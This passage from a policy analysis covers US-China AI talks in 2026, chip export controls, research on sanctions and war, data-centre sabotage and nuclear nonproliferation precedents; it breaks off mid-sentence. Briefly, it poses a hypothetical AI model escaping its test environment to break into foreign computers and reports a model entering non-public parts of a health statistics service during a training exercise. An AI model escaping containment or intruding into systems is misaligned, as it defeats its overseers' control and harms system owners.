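President Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing went ahead despite tensions between the two countries. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American measures from around that time, including sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries and a White House memo accusing Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI.

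Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing achieved on AI. Stan reports that shared safety standards were discussed but not agreed. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the leaders agreed to launch talks between their governments, the first on AI under Trump. Both accounts can be right if the leaders agreed only to hold talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

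That summer, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected more American restrictions whatever happened. If China's leaders agree, they see the talks as a sign of American weakness and are unlikely to offer concessions just to stay in them.

### Washington in September

Xi's visit to Washington produced the most concrete result so far. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. China's list of eight outcomes, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes both. Neither account mentions a deal on chips.

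The channel is meant to keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. For example, a Chinese model might escape its test environment and break into American computers, and a quick warning could persuade American officials that China had not ordered it. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But neither government has defined what counts as an incident or explained what it must tell the other.

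The missing definition matters more for AI than for missiles, because everyone recognises a missile launch. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. A similar intrusion into a Chinese system might call for a warning, or it might count as an ordinary security fault for the company to fix. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, so it was probably not yet in use.

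The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel for reducing AI risk, because the worst outcome of a misunderstood incident would be a military response.

### Shenzhen, three days after the new rule

Restrictions continued between the autumn summits. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry protested, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The remote-access rule followed on 16 November.

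Before the rule, Bessent expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The official Chinese account of the 19 November meeting is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but Xinhua reports no agreement on AI and does not mention the dialogue or chips.

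Bessent went further in a television interview the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's two descriptions differ, because a ban on autonomous "major" actions would still allow a drone to choose small targets by itself. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

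In September the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and China's official list of outcomes still called it artificial intelligence. This is another reason to be careful with an agreement that only one side has described.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What one side said | Chips |
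|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | US concern about misuse of AI | China complained about restrictions |
| Lima, Nov 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | Xi criticised technology restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | – | No discussion, according to the US trade representative |
| Washington, Sept 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Xi urged safeguards, and Trump resisted curbs | Absent from both lists of outcomes |
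| Shenzhen, Nov 2026 | No AI agreement in China's account | Bessent reported an understanding on military AI | Absent from China's account |

### Did either government tie the talks to chips?

Neither government has publicly made AI talks depend on chip controls. The best test came on 17 November, when China had a new grievance, the remote-access rule, two days before a summit. Its commerce and foreign ministries both protested that day, but in the statements carried by Global Times and Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

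Bessent also treated the subjects separately. He said competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use, and in the same interview he defended the new limits on remote access. Officials may have linked the issues in private, and a government that wanted a concession on chips might prefer not to say so publicly.

The AI and trade negotiations are organisationally linked. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed both subjects at the same meetings in September, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places the AI discussions within the economic consultations. This link probably helped get AI onto the agenda, because both governments badly wanted the trade talks to continue. But a breakdown over tariffs or minerals could also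 end the AI talks, even if the two sides had no disagreement about safety.

The obstacles visible in 2026 had little to do with chips. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China was no keener on measures that required sacrifice. Xi called for safeguards, which committed him to little while Trump was refusing them, but China dismissed as fearmongering a proposal by AI companies to slow down.

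The record doesn't show that controls forced China to negotiate, either. The United States proposed the alert system, and China had been calling for international AI governance for years. Pressure might still explain why China agreed, but China gave up almost nothing by agreeing, so pressure isn't needed to explain it.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated about nuclear weapons for decades while a Western embargo restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. They set up a hotline and signed a partial test ban in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missiles. In 1987 American politicians were furious to learn that a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. That December the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspections on each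 other's territory.

When arms control did break down, the main causes were military moves rather than the embargo. In January 1980, President Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by cutting grain and technology sales and asking the Senate to postpone a vote on the SALT II treaty. The Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in 1983 because the United States had begun to deploy new missiles in Europe.

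Explicitly linking one issue to another worked badly in 1974, when Congress refused normal trade terms to the Soviet Union unless it let its citizens emigrate. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement, and Jewish emigration, which Congress had hoped to increase, fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Arms talks, which Congress had left out of the bargain, continued and led to SALT II. This fits the earlier example, in which agreements that ask little of either side or benefit both do better when negotiated separately.

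The precedent is encouraging, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in that the advanced chips the United States withholds are also what an AI treaty would probably count. The embargo covered goods such as computers and machine tools, while the treaties limited missiles, so the Soviet Union could accept a limit on missiles without discussing computers. A negotiator who proposed a limit on AI compute, by contrast, could hardly avoid discussing who may buy chips.

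The Western embargo was also older than the arms treaties, so Soviet negotiators knew which restrictions they faced. American chip rules, by contrast, change every few months. China may hesitate to accept a long-term limit if it can't predict what new restriction will arrive just before the next summit.

### How much does the 2026 record show?

The events of 2026 are good evidence that new chip controls don't always destroy cooperation. If they did, China would probably have cancelled the Shenzhen meeting or at least suspended the dialogue. Instead, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin for nuclear talks on the same trip, which PBS News' *Trump's Asia reset* (2026) had described beforehand as historic.

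But Chinese leaders had other reasons to stay in the talks. They wanted to keep the trade truce and lower tariffs, and Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. If there had been no truce to protect, the same rule might have ended the talks.

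There is also a selection effect, because American officials chose when to issue the rule and could have waited a week if they expected it to wreck the summit. Controls that a government issues just before a meeting are therefore likely to be ones that it expects the meeting to survive. We can't tell from the record what would have happened if officials had issued a control that they held back as too provocative.

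We also cannknow what the leaders would have agreed to without the rule. China's account of Shenzhen does not mention the exchange of test methods that Bessent hoped for. The rule could explain the omission, but only weakly, because China's summary of the September agreement had also left out such details. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow it. Chip controls add to that distrust, but so do Taiwan, spying allegations and the accusations of AI theft.

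The larger uncertainty is about agreements that nobody has yet tried to negotiate. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the incident channel removes 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk, while a verified limit on AI would remove 5. A chip control that was certain to destroy the channel would add 0.1 points of risk. A control that left the channel alone but lowered the chance of the limit by only 4 percentage points would add

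$$0.04 \times 5 = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

which is twice as much. A drop of that size would leave no trace in the diplomatic record of 2026, because neither government has put such a limit on the table.

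## Can economic restrictions lead to armed conflict?

Economic restrictions can lead to armed conflict if they convince the target that it must fight soon or become too weak to fight. The best-known example is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, although historians disagree about how much it mattered. A moderate restriction can also prevent a war by slowing the growth of a state that others fear. Chip controls have probably changed the risk of war over Taiwan only slightly so far, but a much more complete cut-off could increase it.

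### Do states fight more after sanctions?

Most of the evidence concerns "militarized disputes", in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success* (Petrescu, 2010) mentions a 1995 dispute in which a Nicaraguan coast guard vessel boarded four Honduran fishing boats and arrested their crews. Few militarized disputes become wars, so a sanction that makes disputes more common doesn't necessarily make wars more common.

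Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that between 1948 and 1998 the use of force became significantly more likely after a sanction, especially if a democracy had imposed it. They think elected governments choose sanctions that cost their own voters little, so the target doubts their resolve and refuses to yield. The sanctioning government must then back down in public or escalate.

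Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, doubts this explanation because targets know that every sender tries to keep its own costs low. Venteicher argues that a sender starts with a threat, imposes sanctions if the threat fails, and uses force only if it cares enough about the issue. In data for 1971 to 2000, two states were more likely to fight in the year after one sanctioned the other, but the pattern is clear only after the Cold War. If Venteicher is right, sanctions often precede force because governments use both in their most serious disputes.

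Sanctions may also expose the target to conflict with states that had no part in them. Peterson and Drury's *Sanctioning violence* (2011), which covers 1914 to 2000, finds that such states are more likely to start disputes with the target, particularly when the sender is a large democracy. A sanction marks the target as an outcast and weakens its economy, which makes it an easier victim. This is unlikely to matter for China, which has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armed forces.

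Petrescu, by contrast, found that sanctions can make further conflict less likely. Thirty of the participants in military disputes after 1914 faced sanctions for taking part. Sanctions by a large country or organisation lowered the target's chance of entering another dispute within five years by 8 percentage points, a modest reduction given that the average chance in the data was 76%. For all senders together, the effect was not statistically significant.

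| | Period | Who might fight | Effect of a sanction on the chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lektzian and Sprecher | 1948–1998 | Sender and target | Higher |
| Venteicher | 1971–2000 | Sender and target | Higher, mainly since 1990 |
| Peterson and Drury | 1914–2000 | An outside state and the target | Higher |
| Petrescu | 1914–2001 | The target and a new opponent | 8 points lower if the sender is large |

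These findings conflict less than they seem to. Petrescu studied states that had already been in a dispute, and did not count a second dispute between the same two opponents. The result suggests that punishing a state for fighting discourages it from starting a dispute with a different opponent, but chip controls don't punish China for fighting anyone. Petrescu also found a deterrent effect only when the sender's economy was more than a hundred times as large as the target's, and the American and Chinese economies are roughly equal in size.

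### Why the cause is hard to find

Hostile states sanction and fight each other more often, so sanctions and fighting would be correlated even if neither caused the other. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of states, 100 are hostile and 900 are calm. Each hostile pair has a 10% chance of a military dispute each year and each calm pair has a 1% chance, with or without sanctions. Sanctions are in force in half of the hostile pairs and 5% of the calm ones.

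| | Hostile pairs | Calm pairs | Expected disputes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions | 50 | 45 | 5.45 | 5.7% |
| Without sanctions | 50 | 855 | 13.55 | 1.5% |

Pairs of governments with sanctions between them have disputes nearly four times as often as pairs without, even though the sanctions have no effect on disputes. Researchers try to remove this distortion by controlling for factors such as alliances, trade and past disputes, but they can't measure everything that makes two governments hostile.

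Fighting can also lead to sanctions. In statistical models that estimate both effects together, using data from 1945 to 2001, sanctions make conflict more likely and conflict makes sanctions more likely. This is better evidence than a simple correlation. But such models can separate the two effects only if they include a factor that leads to sanctions without directly affecting the chance of conflict, and it is hard to think of many such factors.

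The same distortion could exaggerate the danger of sanctions in another way. If a government imposes sanctions when it would otherwise have attacked, some fighting may follow even though the sanctions prevented more. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that sanctions should be compared with what would have happened without them. A government that imposes sanctions can end up worse off than before but still have avoided a worse outcome.

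An older test by Morgan and Schwebach, which Venteicher describes, found slightly less conflict when countries imposed sanctions. But a result at least that strong would turn up about one time in six even if sanctions had no effect. The evidence was much clearer that a large gap in military power reduced the chance of conflict, but there is no such gap between the United States and China.

### The arithmetic of preventive war

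War is wasteful, so two governments that agree about who would win should be able to settle instead. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Both do better if the weak country hands over 80% of what they would have fought over.

A settlement is harder to reach when one side is growing stronger, because it can't credibly promise not to demand more later. This commitment problem can lead the other side to start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid a weaker position later.

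McCormack and Pascoe show how a sanction can remove the motive to attack a rival before it grows stronger. Suppose the sender and the target each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, the prize is worth 1, and war would do 0.1 of damage to each side. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to either side. A state that waits will get a settlement equal to its later chance of winning. If the target is growing so fast that the sender's chance will fall to 0.3, the sender does better to attack now. If a restriction slows the target enough to keep the sender's chance at 0.42, the sender does better to wait.

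The same logic can run the other way. Suppose the restriction is so severe that the *target's* chance will fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to the target and waiting is worth 0.3, so the target has a reason to attack. If its chance will fall only to 0.42, waiting is better. In general, a state gains from fighting now if

$$p_{\text{now}} - c > p_{\text{later}}$$

where *p* is its chance of winning and *c* is its cost of war.

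| Restriction | Target's later chance | Sender's later chance | Who gains by fighting now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | The sender |
| Moderate | 0.58 | 0.42 | Nobody |
| Strict | 0.42 | 0.58 | Nobody |
| Very severe | 0.30 | 0.70 | The target |

With these numbers, the restriction keeps the peace only if it leaves the target's later chance between 0.4 and 0.6. If the sender went too far, it could still keep the peace by immediately giving the target something worth at least 0.1. A promise to lift the restriction later would not be enough, because a sender that has gained so much from the restriction has little reason to lift it.

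Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* describes one of McCormack and Pascoe's cases, the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran depended on Western spare parts, and by the end of the war only 12 of its 500 helicopters could fly. This shows that withholding supplies can weaken an army without provoking an attack on the sender. The case is weaker evidence on whether withholding supplies prevents wars, because Iran was already fighting one and could hardly have fought a second.

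The safe range grows as war does more damage. If each side lost 0.5 by fighting in the example, fighting now would be worth nothing, and no expected decline would make it attractive. Nuclear weapons should have this effect on the United States and China. James Fearon argues in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI is unlikely to change this. An attacker would need to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could never test. The defender could also use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks.

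### Oil and Japan in 1941

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought roughly 80% of its oil from the United States. In July its troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps, and within weeks Japan could buy almost no oil. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded South-East Asia, where the Dutch oil fields were one of its main objectives.

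Japan's leaders' reasoning largely matched the model. At the end of July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. He later compared the country to a patient who would probably die without a dangerous operation. Naval planners expected the Japanese fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30% in 1944.

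That forecast complicates the case. Japan's fleet was losing ground because the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme in 1940, so Japan would have had a reason to fight early even with plenty of oil, although the embargo brought the deadline much closer.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a full oil embargo. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argue that he meant to keep selling Japan some oil under licence, and that officials such as Dean Acheson turned the freeze into a full embargo by refusing to release the money to pay for it. Waldo Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt wanted the pressure, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson and Utley are right, a sender can exceed the safe range by accident, because the officials who run a restriction decide how severe it is in practice.

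Historians also disagree about how much the embargo contributed to the war. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the United States froze Japanese assets, Japan's leaders had resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart traces the conflict to Japanese officers who had wanted economic self-sufficiency for decades and were willing to conquer other countries to get it. On this view, the embargo was a response to expansion that would have continued anyway. But American naval planners warned in July that an embargo would probably lead to an early attack on Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and Roosevelt had said that continued oil sales had helped keep war out of the South Pacific.

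Japan could also have given up its conquests instead of going to war. The United States demanded that it withdraw from China, but the army refused. Scott Sagan describes a long debate in Tokyo between two choices that the leaders hated. The embargo therefore probably explains the timing of Japan's attack better than it explains the underlying conflict. The embargo was dangerous because it combined a short deadline with a demand that Japan's leaders would rather fight than accept.

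### Does chip denial make a war over Taiwan more likely?

Chips differ from oil in ways that make the Japanese case less alarming. Warships burn fuel, but a chip works for years, so a ban doesn't set a date by which China's armed forces would run out of what they need to operate. Japan could also hope to capture oil wells and use them. If China captured TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it would still need foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and engineers to run them, and the factories might not survive the fighting.

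A better argument that chip denial raises the risk is that it leaves China with less to lose. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, study this effect in a model of Russia and Ukraine. Each government privately knows part of what a war would cost it and may bluff to get a better settlement, so talks sometimes fail. If the two governments' average costs of war are *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, the probability of peace is

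$$s = \frac{(C_1 + C_2)^2}{\eta^2} \quad \text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

where η measures how uncertain the costs are. If the combined cost is just high enough to guarantee peace, a fall of 3% lowers the chance of peace to 0.97<sup>2</sup>, or about 94%.

After Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. According to the model, this reduced Ukraine's losses in a future war by nearly two percentage points of its consumption but raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how leaders weigh economic costs, so they illustrate how reducing trade could make war more likely but don't prove that it caused the 2022 invasion.

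Chip controls may have had a similar effect on China. Before 2022, a war over Taiwan would have cut China off from TSMC's best AI chips, but it has now lost legal access to most of them. A war would hurt American AI far more than Chinese AI, because Nvidia depends on TSMC, while Huawei gets most of its processors from factories in China. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about the AI race might see some advantage in a war that shut TSMC down, although American companies would still have the chips they had already installed.

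This argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a war would disrupt most of its other trade. A war would also risk going nuclear, and losing access to AI chips is minor compared with that.

The motive for a preventive war looks weaker still. China's military position around Taiwan has been improving for decades, which gives it a reason to wait. Chip controls would have to outweigh that trend before China's leaders expected their position to worsen. China also has ways to limit its decline in AI, including its own chip industry. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. A government that doesn't expect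 AGI to decide the balance of power is unlikely to invade Taiwan over it.

Controls could even reduce the risk of war. If they slow the Chinese military's use of AI, they lower China's chance of winning a war today as well as later. They could also remove an American motive for war, because the United States has less need to use force if it can preserve its lead by withholding chips. The entry for armed conflict in the first section's sum could therefore be negative.

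But controls already in force are a poor threat. Mayer and colleagues calculate that the sanctions in place against Russia by 2024 could have prevented the 2022 invasion if other countries had credibly threatened them in 2021. That threat would have depended on Russia believing it could avoid the sanctions by staying at peace. The United States can't deter an attack on Taiwan by threatening to cut off chips that China has already lost, unless it first restores access and makes that access depend on peace. It can still threaten to withhold the chips and chipmaking parts it sells to China, but a complete ban would remove that option.

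Nobody can measure the overall effect, but an invented example shows how large it would have to be to matter. Suppose the chance of a war over Taiwan is 1% a year without chip controls, or about 5% over five years. Controls that raised this five-year risk by a fifth would add one percentage point, the figure in the first section's example. Controls that raised it by half would add 2.5 points, enough to cancel the net benefit in that example. Even an increase of a fifth would be large for the current controls, given how many other things affect a decision to invade. A total cut-off during a crisis, combined with a demand that China's leaders could not accept, would be much more like the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941.

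### Sabotage and attacks on data centres

A state that can't get enough chips might try to damage its rival's AI projects instead. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang think the threat of such sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In their account, if one state came close to building a superintelligence on its own, its rivals would secretly corrupt its training runs or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips from dangerous actors.

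Those two policies may interfere with each other. A state that is close behind can hope to win the race, but one that chip controls have left far behind has little to gain from continuing and more reason to sabotage the leader. However, the controls may also limit its ability to carry out sabotage. Chinese models still trail American ones at hacking, and a state with weaker hacking tools will find it harder to corrupt a well-defended project.

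In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly than to stop another state from gaining one, which makes the leader the more likely attacker. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has said that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include strikes on Chinese data centres. A Chinese official who hears these proposals while the United States is tightening its chip controls might reasonably see the proposals and the controls as parts of one plan.

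The risk of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the fear of a decisive AI weapon could provoke an attack even if no such weapon is possible. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that being first to use AGI in war would bring a smaller advantage than many people expect, because armies adapt to each other and great powers are hard to defeat quickly. Leaders who accept this have less reason to attack. As the newsletter Import AI discusses, trying to get governments to take AI seriously by telling leaders it will transform the world may also make them more willing to attack a rival's project.

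Mueller suggests three ways to prevent attacks. A state can protect its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by being open or sharing technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Chip denial makes reassurance harder, since it withholds technology that a state might otherwise offer to share. Protection therefore fits best with chip controls. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour protection because it doesn't require the United States to slow its progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also prefers resilience to threats of preventive war, but combines it with mutual restraint.

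States have already attacked data centres in wartime. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, Fortune (2026) reported. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the Emirati sites deliberately, and Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also mentions attacks in Russia and Ukraine. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that in early December Iran's security chief threatened to strike AI data centres if the war with the United States resumed.

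These attacks show that cheap weapons can damage expensive computing facilities, but Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, so they aren't evidence that chip controls provoke such attacks. If China openly bombed an American data centre, it would be starting a war with a nuclear power, so secret sabotage is the more realistic danger.

A data centre's customers may also affect its risk of sabotage. As long as Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore, China would damage its own AI industry by sabotaging the data centres they use. If the remote-access rule drives those companies out, China would lose that reason for restraint.

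## When has control of supply worked without escalation?

Control of supply has changed governments' behaviour without escalation, mostly in states that also relied on the supplier for protection. In the 1970s the United States used its control over reactors, fuel and loans to hold back nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and neither retaliated. The nearest precedent for a rival as strong as China is CoCom, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc. It lasted from 1950 to 1994 without causing a war, but it only delayed Soviet technological progress and won no concessions.

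Trade limits have also avoided retaliation when the affected states helped write them. The best example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. By contrast, the European Union acted alone against airlines' carbon emissions in 2012 and backed down within a year.

### Deterring a programme and stopping one

Until the mid-1970s the United States did not consistently punish countries that tried to build nuclear weapons. Congress then began to pass laws that required penalties, which made it harder for a president to ignore a friendly country's programme. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist who studied this change.

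Miller gives the new laws much of the credit in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), which analyses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Once the threat of sanctions was credible, states that depended on the United States were less likely to start a programme. Miller measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops.

Sanctions did much worse against nuclear programmes that had already begun. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, reports that sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 such cases. This reflects the same selection effect, because states that depended on the United States mostly didn't start programmes. The United States therefore ended up sanctioning countries such as North Korea and Libya, which had little American trade or aid to lose.

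Imposed sanctions could still work on a government that had underestimated them. Miller (2014) argues in a doctoral thesis that this explains why they worked on Taiwan, which started its programme before the sanctions laws existed and found out later how much it stood to lose.

A threat also has to leave the target a way out. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller lists three requirements: the target must believe the threat, the sanctions must cost more than the weapons are worth, and the target must expect to avoid them by giving up. A simple inequality combines the three. A government has reason to stop if

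$$(p_{\text{go}} - p_{\text{stop}})\,C > B$$

where *B* is the value it puts on the weapons, *C* is the harm that sanctions would do, *p*<sub>go</sub> is the chance of sanctions if it carries on and *p*<sub>stop</sub> is the chance of sanctions if it stops. Dependence raises *C*. The American laws raised *p*<sub>go</sub>. A credible assurance of relief lowers *p*<sub>stop</sub>.

Other changes in the 1970s could explain the decline in new programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their rules a few years later. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. Since the late 1970s, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme, although several others have. Export rules alone should have affected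 both groups.

That pattern is good evidence that dependence mattered, but weaker evidence of how much the threat itself mattered, because countries close to the United States also have its protection and so have less need for a bomb. The data also cover so few programmes that one or two cases can shift the estimates a lot.

### What civilian nuclear help bought

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build a bomb. This help gave them a reason to agree, and it also made them dependent on suppliers. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a larger share of easily split atoms than natural uranium. A country that can't enrich uranium has to keep buying fuel for as long as it runs such a reactor. When Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* appeared in 2017, 31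 countries had nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

Sweden shows how cheap supply can work better than a ban. In the late 1940s it planned to generate electricity and make plutonium for weapons in the same reactors. The United States then kept the price of enriched uranium low, partly to attract buyers to reactors that were less useful for making bombs. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that these reactors made more financial sense than their own design. The fuel came with American inspections, so choosing the cheaper reactors made a weapons programme harder. Sweden had other reasons to give up on nuclear weapons, but Miller considers this one significant.

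Teaching countries to run reactors could also bring them closer to a bomb. Miller tested this with data for 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. After he allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting one were still about 40% higher, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among countries that sought a bomb, four of the nine with a power programme got one, as did three of the eight without.

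Civilian nuclear trade also made weapons programmes easier to notice. American intelligence underestimated weapons programmes 15% of the time when the country had a nuclear power programme and 52% of the time when it did not. It was not much more accurate overall in the first group, because it overestimated 48% of the programmes there and 15% in the second. Miller's figures come from declassified assessments, which may not be typical. Still, a supplier that overestimates the threat is more likely to act in time, and the United States sanctioned countries with power programmes more than three times as often as those without.

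Selling chips gives a supplier less leverage than selling reactor fuel, because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while chips can keep working for years without resupply. Renting out computing power is more like selling fuel, because the customer depends on continued access.

### South Korea gives up a plant

In the early 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, doubted that American troops would stay and began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government planned to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or bombs.

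Canada acted first, refusing to go ahead with a reactor sale to South Korea unless the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea's parliament ratified the treaty in March 1975, according to Yoon (2008).

The United States then tried to stop the plant itself. Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff described the plan in a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The embassy would ask South Korea to give up the plant and point out that going ahead could endanger American nuclear help, especially a pending loan for the country's second American-built reactor. In another memorandum, Lodal and Elliott warned that South Korea might accept little more than this request.

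South Korea refused at first. When the Koreans brought up Japan, the American ambassador replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). A declassified document in the National Security Archive describes the South Koreans as partly bluffing and expecting the Americans to give way, and recommends keeping up the pressure. Another document there warns that the plant could make it hard to maintain American support for the security relationship.

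By December 1975 South Korea was asking what nuclear help it would get if it cancelled the plant. The United States offered to send experts, but only after the cancellation. Canada would sell the reactor only if South Korea first promised not to build the plant. South Korea postponed the plant indefinitely and signed the Canadian deal on 26 January 1976.

France could have undone all this by insisting on the sale, but Kissinger made it easier for the French to cooperate. In *State Department telegram 299089*, now in the National Security Archive, he wrote that the United States did not want to keep French companies out of ordinary reactor and fuel sales. A supplier is more willing to give up one dangerous product if it doesn't suspect its partners of wanting the rest of its business.

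The American demand was narrow, so South Korea lost only one plant, which it did not need for electricity, and kept its reactors, its loan and its alliance. Some of its scientists remained interested, however, and in 2004 the government admitted that they had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

### Taiwan and fifteen years of inspections

Taiwan promised to stop several times before it did. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, tells the story from declassified documents:

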